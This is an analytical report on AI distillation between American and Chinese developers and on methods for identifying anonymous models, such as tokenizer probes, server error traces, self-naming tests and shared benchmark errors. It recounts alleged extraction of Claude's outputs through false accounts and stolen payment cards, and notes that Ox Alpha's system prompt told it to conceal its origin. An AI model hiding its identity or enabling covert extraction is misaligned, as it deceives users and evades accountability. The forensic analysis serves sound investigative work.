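These papers show that the researchers collected the answers and trained models on them, so outsiders do not have to infer this from traffic patterns. But they describe particular research projects, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong project used thousands of answers, while Anthropic counts millions of exchanges. The papers do not show that Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen models on the outputs of American models. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters. The government documents encourage distillation, partly to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

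### From collected answers to a better model

A provider's request logs record the account and location each request came from, the prompt and the model's answer. The provider can often use these logs to work out who is behind a group of accounts and which abilities they are trying to copy. Sometimes the requests also show how the outputs are used in training. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic could therefore presumably see in those requests what SenseTime was doing with the transcripts.

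In other cases it is less clear whether the collected answers were used for training. Anthropic states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not explain how it knows what went into each version. A provider cannot tell from its own logs how many answers the other developer discarded, how it mixed the rest with other data, or what effect they had on the trained model.

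Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. CNAS writes that even divided among the three developers, the extracted text would exceed the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude".

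CNAS overstates the comparison. Dividing the text equally would give each developer 8 to 21 times as much as R1's fine-tuning set, which is about one order of magnitude. The actual division was also very unequal. In the February figures, DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total. At Lambert's rate, that is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS's point does hold for Moonshot and MiniMax, and DeepSeek's traffic was far larger in July 2026.

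To measure the effect directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers:

G = S(D + T) − S(D)

Here D is the developer's other training data, T is the text from the teacher, S is the score of the model trained on the data in brackets, and G is the gain from distillation. According to CNAS, outsiders can't run this experiment because they lack the developer's starting model, its data and the distilled text, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if G were known, it might greatly overstate how much the developer depended on its teacher. Without Claude, a company would probably have used a substitute, such as answers from its own models or examples written by paid experts. Its dependence is the gap between the model it made and the one it would have made with that substitute.

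Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench Verified, than on abstract ones, such as the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but the pattern could also arise if Chinese developers chose to use scarce computing power on skills that customers pay for.

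No measurement is available of how much distillation has helped Chinese models, and people close to the subject disagree widely. The American agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. According to The Next Web, they also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of the data it got by distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs' published research contains genuine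 innovations.

Some indirect evidence suggests that distillation is worthwhile. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gives no figures. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved openly available models on specific benchmarks. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to invest in distillation if it did not pay off. This is a good reason to think that the companies expected a benefit, but it is weak evidence of its size, because buying answers costs far less than training a large model and even a modest improvement could justify the expense.

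### Claims about American developers

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusation against Moonshot in July 2026 with one of its own. "As we understand it," its spokesperson said, "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The ministry named no company and offered no evidence. It also called the American accusations baseless, partly because Chinese models had come out so soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. A short interval is weak evidence for either side, since distillation is supposed to speed up development.

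The ministry was more specific on 9 September, when it replied to the agencies' advisory. It said that American companies' own reports on their models disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), refers instead to distillation of "a large number of Chinese models". The Chinese text more naturally means that American companies distil on a large scale. The ministry again named no company or report.

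At least one disclosure fits the ministry's description. Thinking Machines has said that it used outputs of Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune Inkling. Harvey used Kimi K2.6 to grade attempts by its closed legal model, Tenet, during training. This is a second example if the definition applied to Chinese developers also applies to American ones. Anthropic counts the use of Claude as a grader as part of DeepSeek's distillation campaign, and CNAS treats grading as one of four methods of distillation. The ministry's claim is therefore true of some American companies, but two examples do not establish "many" or "extensive". CNAS's term "adversarial distillation" could not apply to an American company, because CNAS defines it as extraction from American systems for a foreign adversary.

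In the most prominent reported case, Bloomberg said in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss to train a new model by distillation. That model became Muse Spark, which was closed when Meta launched it. The report is more specific than anything the ministry has offered, since it identifies both the student and the teachers. But it relies on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot tell from it which version of Qwen Meta used or how much Qwen contributed. Meta has since released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, so researchers can examine that version directly.

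Muse Spark was the teacher model for Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Glimmer would therefore descend indirectly from Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss, even if Meta never trained it on those models' answers.

No comparable public case involves a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) argued in July that the borrowing went both ways, but the examples were American products built on Chinese open models. Like Composer, those products reuse the weights of an open model, and they are not evidence that a leading American developer distilled a Chinese model.

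The lack of named cases is weaker evidence against American companies distilling Chinese models than it would be against the reverse. Distilling Claude requires sending requests to a server that Anthropic or one of its partners controls, which leaves records. But a company can download Qwen and generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines without Alibaba knowing. American companies could therefore distil Chinese models extensively without the Chinese developers having any record of it. The evidence would have to come from the companies themselves, from insiders, or from tests on the finished models.

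### Permission

The two directions also differ in whether the student's developer had permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it accuses the Chinese developers of gaining access through false identities, stolen payment cards and resellers. Reuters reports that Anthropic's terms also restrict training competing systems on Claude's answers without permission, and that OpenAI has a similar restriction with some exceptions. Distillation of the kind Anthropic describes would therefore have broken its rules on both access and use. Meta, Thinking Machines and Harvey used models whose developers had published the weights for others to use.

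American officials rely on this difference. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation" in July while condemning covert, large-scale distillation. The Chinese ministry disputes which distillation is legitimate. In September it accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by imposing unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

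Whether a developer had permission to train on another model's answers does not affect the lineage of the resulting model. A student model learns the same things from a teacher's answers whether its developer paid for them, generated them from downloaded weights or collected them through false accounts. Customers may be unaware of the distillation even when it was permitted.

Both links of the chain have the most support in the case of Kimi. Cursor and Harvey have confirmed that their closed products, Composer 2 and Tenet, derive from Kimi models. Anthropic and the American agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling Claude for its Kimi models, and the agencies say this began in mid-2025. If the accusation is true, Composer 2 and Tenet may both descend partly from Claude, although nobody has shown which of Claude's answers, if any, went into Kimi K2.5.

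Cursor's own training may also have reduced Claude's contribution to Composer 2. Moonshot allegedly sought mainly Claude's abilities in long-task reasoning, tool use, and coding. Cursor's training covered the same abilities, so it may have overwritten much of what Kimi had learned from Claude about working as an agent.

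## Interface traces and what models say about themselves

A provider such as Anthropic can search its own logs for signs of distillation, but most other people can only send requests to a finished product and study the responses. They usually start by checking technical details or asking the model what it is. The Kimi identifier that Fynn found in Cursor's traffic was an unusually direct clue, and most testers have to work from subtler ones.

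Many of their methods come from work on *stealth models*, which developers release anonymously for testing. These often appear on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. The developer usually comes forward within days or weeks, so everyone can check which guesses were right.

### Counting tokens

Companies usually charge by the token, so their interfaces report how many tokens each request contained. Different tokenizers give different counts for the same text. The raw count is of little use by itself, since the company may have put a system prompt of unknown length before the user's text. But that hidden text normally stays the same from one request to the next, so a tester can remove it by subtraction:

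tokens in added text = count(short prompt + added text) − count(short prompt)

The blog post *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the interface reports 2,014 tokens for "Hello" and 2,018 for "Hello elephant". The extra word added four tokens, which rules out a tokenizer that treats "elephant" as a single token but is consistent with one that splits it into "ele", "p", "h" and "ant". The tester then repeats this with other strings and compares the results with the tokenizers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

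Some strings distinguish tokenizers much better than others. Most tokenizers treat common English words alike but differ on long numbers, emoji and less common scripts. They also differ on *control markers*, the special codes that mark where a text or a speaker's turn begins. A tokenizer that has a marker in its vocabulary counts it as one token, while others split it into several.

Pony Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, was an early success for this method. People first guessed that it was DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.2 or a version of Claude, according to *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face. The blogger compared its token counts with those of four open tokenizers on 17 strings. These are some of the results:

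| String | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A 15-digit number | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| "Hello world" in Russian | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Matches on all 17 strings | – | 16 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

GLM is the model family of the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu. GLM's lead is more convincing than the totals suggest, because six of the 17 strings had the same token count under all four tokenizers and so could not help tell them apart, and because only GLM-4 matched Pony Alpha on the long number and the GLM markers.

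The emoji did not match, and davedean attributed this to a small tokenizer update in a newer model. That was plausible, but a tester who can explain away a mismatch afterwards needs a good deal of other evidence. The token counts pointed to a family of models, and the blogger concluded that Pony Alpha was probably GLM-5 partly because people already expected Z.ai to release GLM-5 that month. Five days after Pony Alpha appeared, Z.ai confirmed that it was part of the GLM-5 system, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*.

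### Ox Alpha

The best-known case began on 20 August 2026, when an unnamed developer put a free model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter. It processed more than 5 trillion tokens on its busiest day, according to Netcraft's *Nobody Claimed Ox Alpha, So Its Impersonators Went Unchallenged* (2026).

The next day, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *又蹭牛来！神秘大模型Ox Alpha匿名上线* (2026) named two main suspects, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Xiaomi had tested a model anonymously before, and some reports said that a tokenizer error in Ox Alpha matched one in Xiaomi's MiMo 2.5. The case for Z.ai was broader. A user had compared Ox Alpha with ten known models on 11 tokenizer probes. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM on all 11, and matched no other company's model on more than four. Ox Alpha and GLM both split one string of digits into 29 tokens, while DeepSeek split it into 98.

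A rough calculation shows how unlikely such a match would be by chance. If an unrelated tokenizer had a 4 in 11 chance of matching on each probe, and the probes were independent, the chance of matching on all of them would be

(4/11)¹¹ ≈ 0.000015

or about 1 in 70,000. The probes are not really independent, because two tokenizers that treat one Asian script alike may well treat another alike too. The true chance is therefore higher, but coincidence is still a poor explanation. A single shared tokenizer error, like the one that pointed to Xiaomi, is much weaker evidence.

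On 24 August the research firm CTGT also published an 11-of-11 match, this time to the GLM-5 series vocabulary, according to The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu*. CTGT's probes included Thai, Korean, Arabic and emoji. The two tests used the same number of probes, so they may not be independent.

Testers also examined the server that ran the model. Their clues differ in how much they prove:

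- *Limits on settings.* Users could not raise Ox Alpha's *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, above 1.0. CTGT used this to rule out Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it matched Z.ai's documented range. Nor could users switch off the model's reasoning, which is also true of the GLM-5 series. Any company can set such limits, so by themselves they narrow the field only a little.
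- *The list of permitted settings.* OpenRouter publishes the settings that each model accepts. Ox Alpha's list was almost identical to that of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newest model. Earlier GLM models had a less restrictive list, and GLM-5.3 had received the new one only two days before Ox Alpha appeared, as 凤凰网 reports. Such a recent change is harder to put down to chance than a long-standing industry habit.
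- *Error messages.* GLM models on Z.ai's own servers return a distinctive complaint about incorrect role information when a request is malformed, and Ox Alpha returned the same one. The financial news site Wallstreetcn adds that Ox Alpha shared an unusual error code, 1210, and Chinese error text with Z.ai's models (张, in *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha“牛来”，使用量已达DeepSeek两倍以上*).
- *Video tokens.* The same article describes a test by a developer, lizikk_zhu, who sent identical videos to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5V-Turbo. The token counts agreed for every video. To produce such a match, the two systems had to sample frames in the same way and adjust in the same way for a video's length and resolution.

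Error messages can distinguish a model's maker from the company that runs it, because the software around the model generates most of them. If another company ran GLM's weights on its own servers, it would get the same token counts as Z.ai, so token counts alone cannot distinguish Z.ai from a company that built on its open weights. But a malformed request would normally produce an error from the other company's own software. A tester can check this by sending the same malformed request to one GLM model on Z.ai's server and on another host. If only Z.ai's server returns the distinctive message, the message is a trace of that server.

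On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed through Bloomberg that Ox Alpha was a new GLM model. It then launched the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, its first GLM-5-series model built from the start to handle text, images and video, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026).

The testers identified the company correctly, but some of their methods were better than others at identifying the version. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes what is evidently the same case. A developer named Shrey sent the model more than 600 requests, using 44 test strings and questions about recent events, and correctly placed it in the GLM-5 generation. The questions about recent events pointed to the base that Z.ai had started from, while the server settings pointed to the version that Z.ai later confirmed. This is understandable, because two versions trained from one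 base can have the same knowledge cutoff. Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 both had a cutoff of about November 2025.

### Hunter Alpha

Five months earlier, many people had misidentified another stealth model, Hunter Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, when developers were waiting for DeepSeek V4. It had about a trillion parameters and could take in up to a million tokens at once, similar to the figures rumoured for V4. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reported that the chatbot described itself as a Chinese model and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, called its reasoning style "probably the strongest signal", because it is hard to disguise.

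On 18 March, Xiaomi's AI team identified Hunter Alpha as an early test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, and OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) now gives the same explanation. The team's head, Luo Fuli, had worked at DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether this explains the resemblance in style.

Competing developers can easily share all the traits that pointed to DeepSeek. Several companies were building models of that size, and models trained on text from the same period will have similar knowledge. People also had one unreleased model in mind and looked for signs of it. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, correctly told Reuters before the announcement that Hunter Alpha was probably not DeepSeek V4, because its token-related behaviour and apparent architecture differed from those of DeepSeek's existing systems.

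Ozkul was right, but he had to assume that DeepSeek would keep its tokenizer for the new version. Developers sometimes change tokenizers, and the emoji count for Pony Alpha suggests that Z.ai made a small change for GLM-5.

### What a matching tokenizer establishes

A good match in token counts on varied strings is strong evidence that two models share a vocabulary, but it does not show that they share weights. Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes several models of different sizes that use the same list of 151,643 ordinary tokens, which Alibaba carried over from the previous generation. Token counts would match across the family even though each model has its own weights.

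According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Ox Alpha has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token, while the earlier GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and uses 40 billion. The two models also differ in how they handle attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Ox Alpha therefore cannot simply be GLM-5.2 under another name. Some parts of its design resemble those of Kimi and DeepSeek models. Token counts could not have revealed these differences or resemblances.

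A tokenizer match also does not show who owns a model. Testers could reasonably infer that Z.ai was behind Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha because developers tend to keep using their own tokenizers. But in an ordinary closed product, the same match could have several explanations, including a renamed GLM, a fine-tuned GLM or an unrelated model with a borrowed vocabulary.

A mismatch does not rule out shared weights. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* (2025) describes a Tibetan language model made by adding Tibetan tokens to Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary, for a total of 165,428 tokens, and then continuing its pre-training. The resulting model descends directly from Qwen's weights but would split Tibetan text into fewer tokens than Qwen2.5-7B would. A tester who used only Tibetan strings might wrongly conclude that the two models were unrelated.

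Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested the method more systematically. He compared 24 pairs of model interfaces of known identity, sending 30 texts to each interface on three occasions, or 4,320 requests in all. He used half of the pairs to set the threshold for a match and the other half to test it. The counts worked as evidence of a shared tokenizer and its surrounding software. But Chen concluded that models from one family can have different counts, so a mismatch alone cannot rule out common descent.

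In the half of the data reserved for the test, 189 of his requests failed and another 157 succeeded without returning a token count, so about one request in six gave no usable result. A careless tester could easily record these as mismatches. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* describes two other problems. Short prompts can produce matches by coincidence, as when three unrelated model families seemed to fit until longer texts separated them. A company that passes requests between the customer and the model can also alter the reported counts.

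That last problem is serious for anyone investigating a closed product whose maker does not want its base model known. Z.ai hid its name but left the token counts and error messages unchanged. A more careful company could replace the error messages with its own and charge by the task instead of the token. Many products, such as assistants inside apps, never show users a token count.

Server traces also identify only the machine that finally answers a request, not every company in between. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, strangers set up chat websites under its name. Netcraft counted 80 new domains containing the name in under a week. These sites stopped working when Z.ai revealed itself and the free listing closed, which strongly suggests they had been relaying messages to the real model. A Z.ai error message on such a site would have been genuine, even though Z.ai had nothing to do with the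 site.

Token counts cannot reveal distillation. A student model learns from its teacher's text but splits that text with its own tokenizer. Kimi's token count for a given text would be the same whether or not Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers.

### Models that give another model's name

People often test for distillation simply by asking a model who it is, but the answer is weak evidence. Kimi K3 sometimes answers that it is Claude when asked in English, and many readers conclude that Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Yet few people conclude that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek, even though Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes answers that it is DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

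Such mistakes are common. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an online survey, sent 32 questions and greetings in English and Chinese to each of 102 models through OpenRouter. Thirty-eight models gave another model's name at least once, in the answer or in the reasoning before it. The highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 27% for Step 3.5 Flash, from China's StepFun. DeepSeek's model tended to call itself ChatGPT, and Kimi K2.5 could introduce itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

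Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, two from the French company Mistral and several Qwen models, gave a wrong name only in Chinese. When asked its name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, but when asked which company had developed it, it answered DeepSeek. If a wrong name showed which company's model had been distilled, Anthropic would have distilled models from both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and nobody has offered other evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, Kimi calling itself Claude adds only a little to the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, which rests on Anthropic's account records.

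### An experiment with the names removed

An experiment from July 2026 shows that a model can learn to call itself by the wrong name even when its training examples never mention one. The researchers took 1,000 everyday requests from a public dataset and collected answers from several models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Claude. They removed every example that contained a model's or company's name or otherwise revealed the model's identity. They then fine-tuned other models on the answers using LoRA, the lightweight method that Harvey used for Tenet. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on human-written answers to the same requests.

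One of the models was OLMo-3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in the version that had been through pre-training but had not yet become an assistant. The researchers asked it 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and counted which family of models it named:

| OLMo-3-32B | Called itself GPT | Called itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25.6% | 4.0% |
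| After answers written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| After GPT-4o's answers | 70.5% | – |
| After Claude Sonnet 4's answers | – | 52.8% |
| After Claude Sonnet 5's answers | – | 54.0% |

With 176 answers in each test, the rise from 2.8% to 52.8% means that OLMo called itself Claude about 93 times instead of five. The fine-tuning examples never included the name, so OLMo must have learned to associate it with Claude's writing style elsewhere, most likely in pre-training. Many web pages show chatbot answers next to the chatbot's name, and a model can learn from these what Claude's answers look like. When fine-tuning teaches it to write that way, it also becomes more likely to use the name.

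To check whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. They then trained the three models most affected by the original answers on the rewritten ones. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of calling itself Claude rose by 28 percentage points, compared with 66 for the original answers. Style therefore explains most of the effect, but some models also respond to the content of the answers.

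The effect also depended on how much the model's pre-training text mentioned its teacher. OLMo's pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times, and training on DeepSeek-V3's answers barely changed the names OLMo gave for itself. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.5 also had little effect. Across nine models not yet trained as assistants, the effect was generally larger in those with more recent training data. The fine-tuned models also tended to name an older, more famous relative of their teacher. For example, a large Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

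Ten finished assistants gave much less regular results. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss only became more likely to call itself GPT. Only Gemini's answers affected Inkling, from Thinking Machines. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen model changed the most. Only some Chinese assistants shifted strongly towards Claude and Gemini, but the researchers did not treat this as evidence of earlier distillation. The other developers may simply have trained their models more firmly to give the right name.

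After training on Claude's answers, the largest Qwen model called itself Claude 40.3% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on answers by people. The researchers then tested whether it had also picked up other traits by asking it 20 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, five times each, and comparing its answers with its teacher's. The Claude-trained model kept Qwen's positions, even though it often identified itself as Claude. It called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as "complex and contested". This is perhaps not surprising, since the 1,000 everyday requests used in training would contain little about Chinese politics. A much larger set of requests on that subject might have changed the answers.

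The researchers ran each set-up only once, with a single random *seed* (the starting number that determines, among other things, the order of the examples), and asked only 22 questions about identity. The rise from about five answers to 93 is still unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences, such as the one between the two Claude teachers, are too small to support any conclusion.

### What a name can and cannot show

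A model may give the wrong name for several reasons. The simplest is that it picked up a famous name from web text and its developer did not teach it another. One commenter on the survey pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022, and fine-tuned without any name, call themselves Siri or Alexa, which is not plausibly a sign of distillation. Web text may also explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in Chinese, if Chinese web pages mention DeepSeek and ChatGPT more often than Claude, and if Anthropic did less to teach the model its name in Chinese.

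Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to identify itself as another model, even when people wrote the training answers. OLMo called itself GPT 25.6% of the time before such fine-tuning and 45.5% after. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model might have taken the higher figure as a sign of distillation from OpenAI's models.

Distillation is another possible cause, and it can leave the name behind even if the developer deletes every mention of the teacher. One way to judge the evidence is to divide the chance of seeing the name in a distilled model by the chance of seeing it in one that was not distilled:

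L = P(name | distilled) / P(name | not distilled)

For OLMo and Claude Sonnet 4, this ratio is 52.8 / 2.8, or about 19, which would be fairly strong evidence. For GPT-4o it is 70.5 / 45.5, or about 1.5, which is close to useless. For DeepSeek-V3 it would be near 1. These figures apply only to OLMo under the conditions of the experiment. Outsiders do not know how often a commercial model would have called itself Claude without distillation, because they do not know which web pages were in its training data or how its developer trained it to give its name.

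The test also detects some countries' models better than others. A model trained mostly on English text is more likely to repeat the name of a Claude or GPT teacher than that of a DeepSeek teacher. American developers could therefore train on Chinese models' answers with less risk of being detected this way.

Even when distillation is the cause, the name a model gives itself does not show how much distillation took place. Training on a thousand ordinary answers, with no specially selected difficult mathematics or programming tasks, was enough to make OLMo call itself Claude half of the time, but is very unlikely to have given it Claude's abilities.

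When a model used through an interface gives another model's name, the name may be correct, because the provider may have forwarded the request to that other model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude. If it did, some customers who got the answer "I am Claude" from Kimi may have been talking to Claude.

A correct name proves even less, because developers can easily supply one by adding a few examples to the fine-tuning data or putting the name in the system prompt. The survey left out 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions, which could have supplied the name. Ox Alpha's system prompt included an instruction not to reveal its origin, according to The Next Web. Hunter Alpha's replies to Reuters indicated that it had information only about its name, its size and how much text it could take in. A company that builds a closed product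 on an open-weight model will normally make the model use the product's name, if only to avoid confusing customers. A product that always gives the correct name may therefore have been built on any base model and trained on any other model's outputs.

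## Inferring lineage from benchmark scores, shared errors and style

Token counts can identify a vocabulary, and error messages can identify a server, but neither shows what a model learned or from what source. To investigate that, people usually compare models' total scores on many benchmarks, their answers to individual questions (especially the wrong ones), or their characteristic words and phrases. Unrelated models are very similar in all of these respects, so a similarity is little evidence of common descent until one knows how much similarity to expect between unrelated models.

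### Score profiles

A model's *score profile* is its list of scores on a set of benchmarks. If a closed model is strong and weak on the same benchmarks as an open-weight model, one may have come from the other, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

But a long list of scores contains much less information than its length suggests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies *principal component analysis* to a large table of models' benchmark scores. This technique finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that explain as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component explains about half of it. All its weights are positive, and the twelve largest fall between 0.19 and 0.30, so a model scores high on this component by doing well on all the benchmarks. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

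The second component is much smaller, and only borderline significant. It favours models that are good at operating computers and finishing office tasks but weak at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values are all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". After suitable rescaling, the score of model m on benchmark b is then roughly

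score ≈ a_b + w_b × G_m + v_b × C_m + noise

Here a_b is the average score on the benchmark, G is the model's general capability, C is its Claudiness, and w and v are the benchmark's weights on G and C. Suppose two companies reach the same G without ever using each other's models. The first two terms are then identical for both models on every benchmark, and only the small Claudiness term and the noise differ. Both models will score high on easy tests and low on hard ones, so their profiles can match closely across dozens of benchmarks even though neither descends from the other.

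One factor also dominates in other analyses. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even for pairs that test different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a strong common factor among 39 models and 14 benchmarks. These figures probably overstate the pattern among competing models of the same age. Epoch AI explains that almost any benchmark will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, which raises the correlations. Epoch AI also filled gaps in its table using the scores of similar models, which may have made the profiles look more alike.

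A model trained on Claude's answers might well acquire a Claude-like profile. But Epoch AI believes Claude has this profile because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and put less effort into mathematics. Another company with the same priorities could develop a similar profile without using Claude.

Comparing benchmark scores can also miss a real descendant. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, and its training improved the model much more on some tests than on others. Someone who compared Composer 2's scores with those of several open models might not have identified Kimi as the base.

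Developers also make their models' scores more alike by preparing for the same tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined 56 models that had only been pre-trained. Among models with equal pre-training compute, those trained after November 2023 led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same examples for each type of task, about 100,000 for multiple choice and 600,000 for mathematics. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

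They could also produce such a lead by giving the practice only to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 and 22.3 points. The practice material did not include the test questions, so this isn't cheating. But it means that a sudden improvement, or a close match with a rival, may only reflect this kind of practice. To remove the effect, a tester has to fine-tune all the models on the same material, which the makers of closed products seldom allow.

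### What a model remembers

Scores on obscure factual questions might be more revealing, because a model learns most of its facts in pre-training. Two versions with the same base should therefore get mostly the same questions right and wrong.

People in an online discussion applied this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On a test of obscure facts from different periods, GPT-5.2 was about half as accurate as GPT-5.1, released a month earlier. One participant concluded that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared an older base, perhaps going back to GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.2 had a new one. Another thought GPT-4.1 was a more likely ancestor than GPT-4o, which was built from the start to handle images and sound.

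There is a rival explanation that needs no new base. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 to admit ignorance more often, and the test counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Overall accuracy is a product of two quantities:

P(correct) = P(answers) × P(correct | answers)

A model can score lower on a test without having forgotten anything, if its maker trains it to answer fewer questions. A model that answers 80% of the questions and gets half of those right scores 40%. If it answers only 40% and still gets half of those right, it scores 20%. A reply in the discussion gave figures for how often each model had guessed, and GPT-5.2's guessing seemed to have dropped too little to explain its lost accuracy. That favours a new base, but the evidence comes from a single obscure test. A better test would require the models to guess every time. Dividing correct answers by attempted ones is not enough,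 because a cautious model attempts the questions it finds easier.

### The same wrong answers

Individual answers contain much more information than total scores, since two models that both score 80% may have missed entirely different questions. Researchers focus on wrong answers because even unrelated models share many right ones. Teachers use the same idea to catch copying when they look for pupils who make the same odd mistakes.

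It is hard to know how many mistakes unrelated models should be expected to share. Two unrelated models that each score 80% on a test of 1,000 four-option questions would both miss 40 questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000) if their errors were independent. If each also chose at random among the three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about a third of those, or 13.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and some wrong options are more attractive than others. Suppose that 750 of the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model misses each of the other 250 with probability 0.8. Each still misses 200. But both now miss 250 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 160. Suppose too that one tempting option on each hard question draws 70% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 15% each. The chance that two wrong answers coincide is then

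0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.535

and the models share about 86 identical wrong answers.

| | Independent errors | Hard questions with a tempting option |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each model misses | 200 | 200 |
| Questions both miss | 40 | 160 |
| Identical wrong answers | 13 | 86 |

The models in this example have nothing in common except the test, but someone who expected 13 identical mistakes and found 86 might take this as proof of copying. The example is deliberately extreme, but real tests do contain very tempting wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their mistakes coincided so often that a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer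 on 98.4%.

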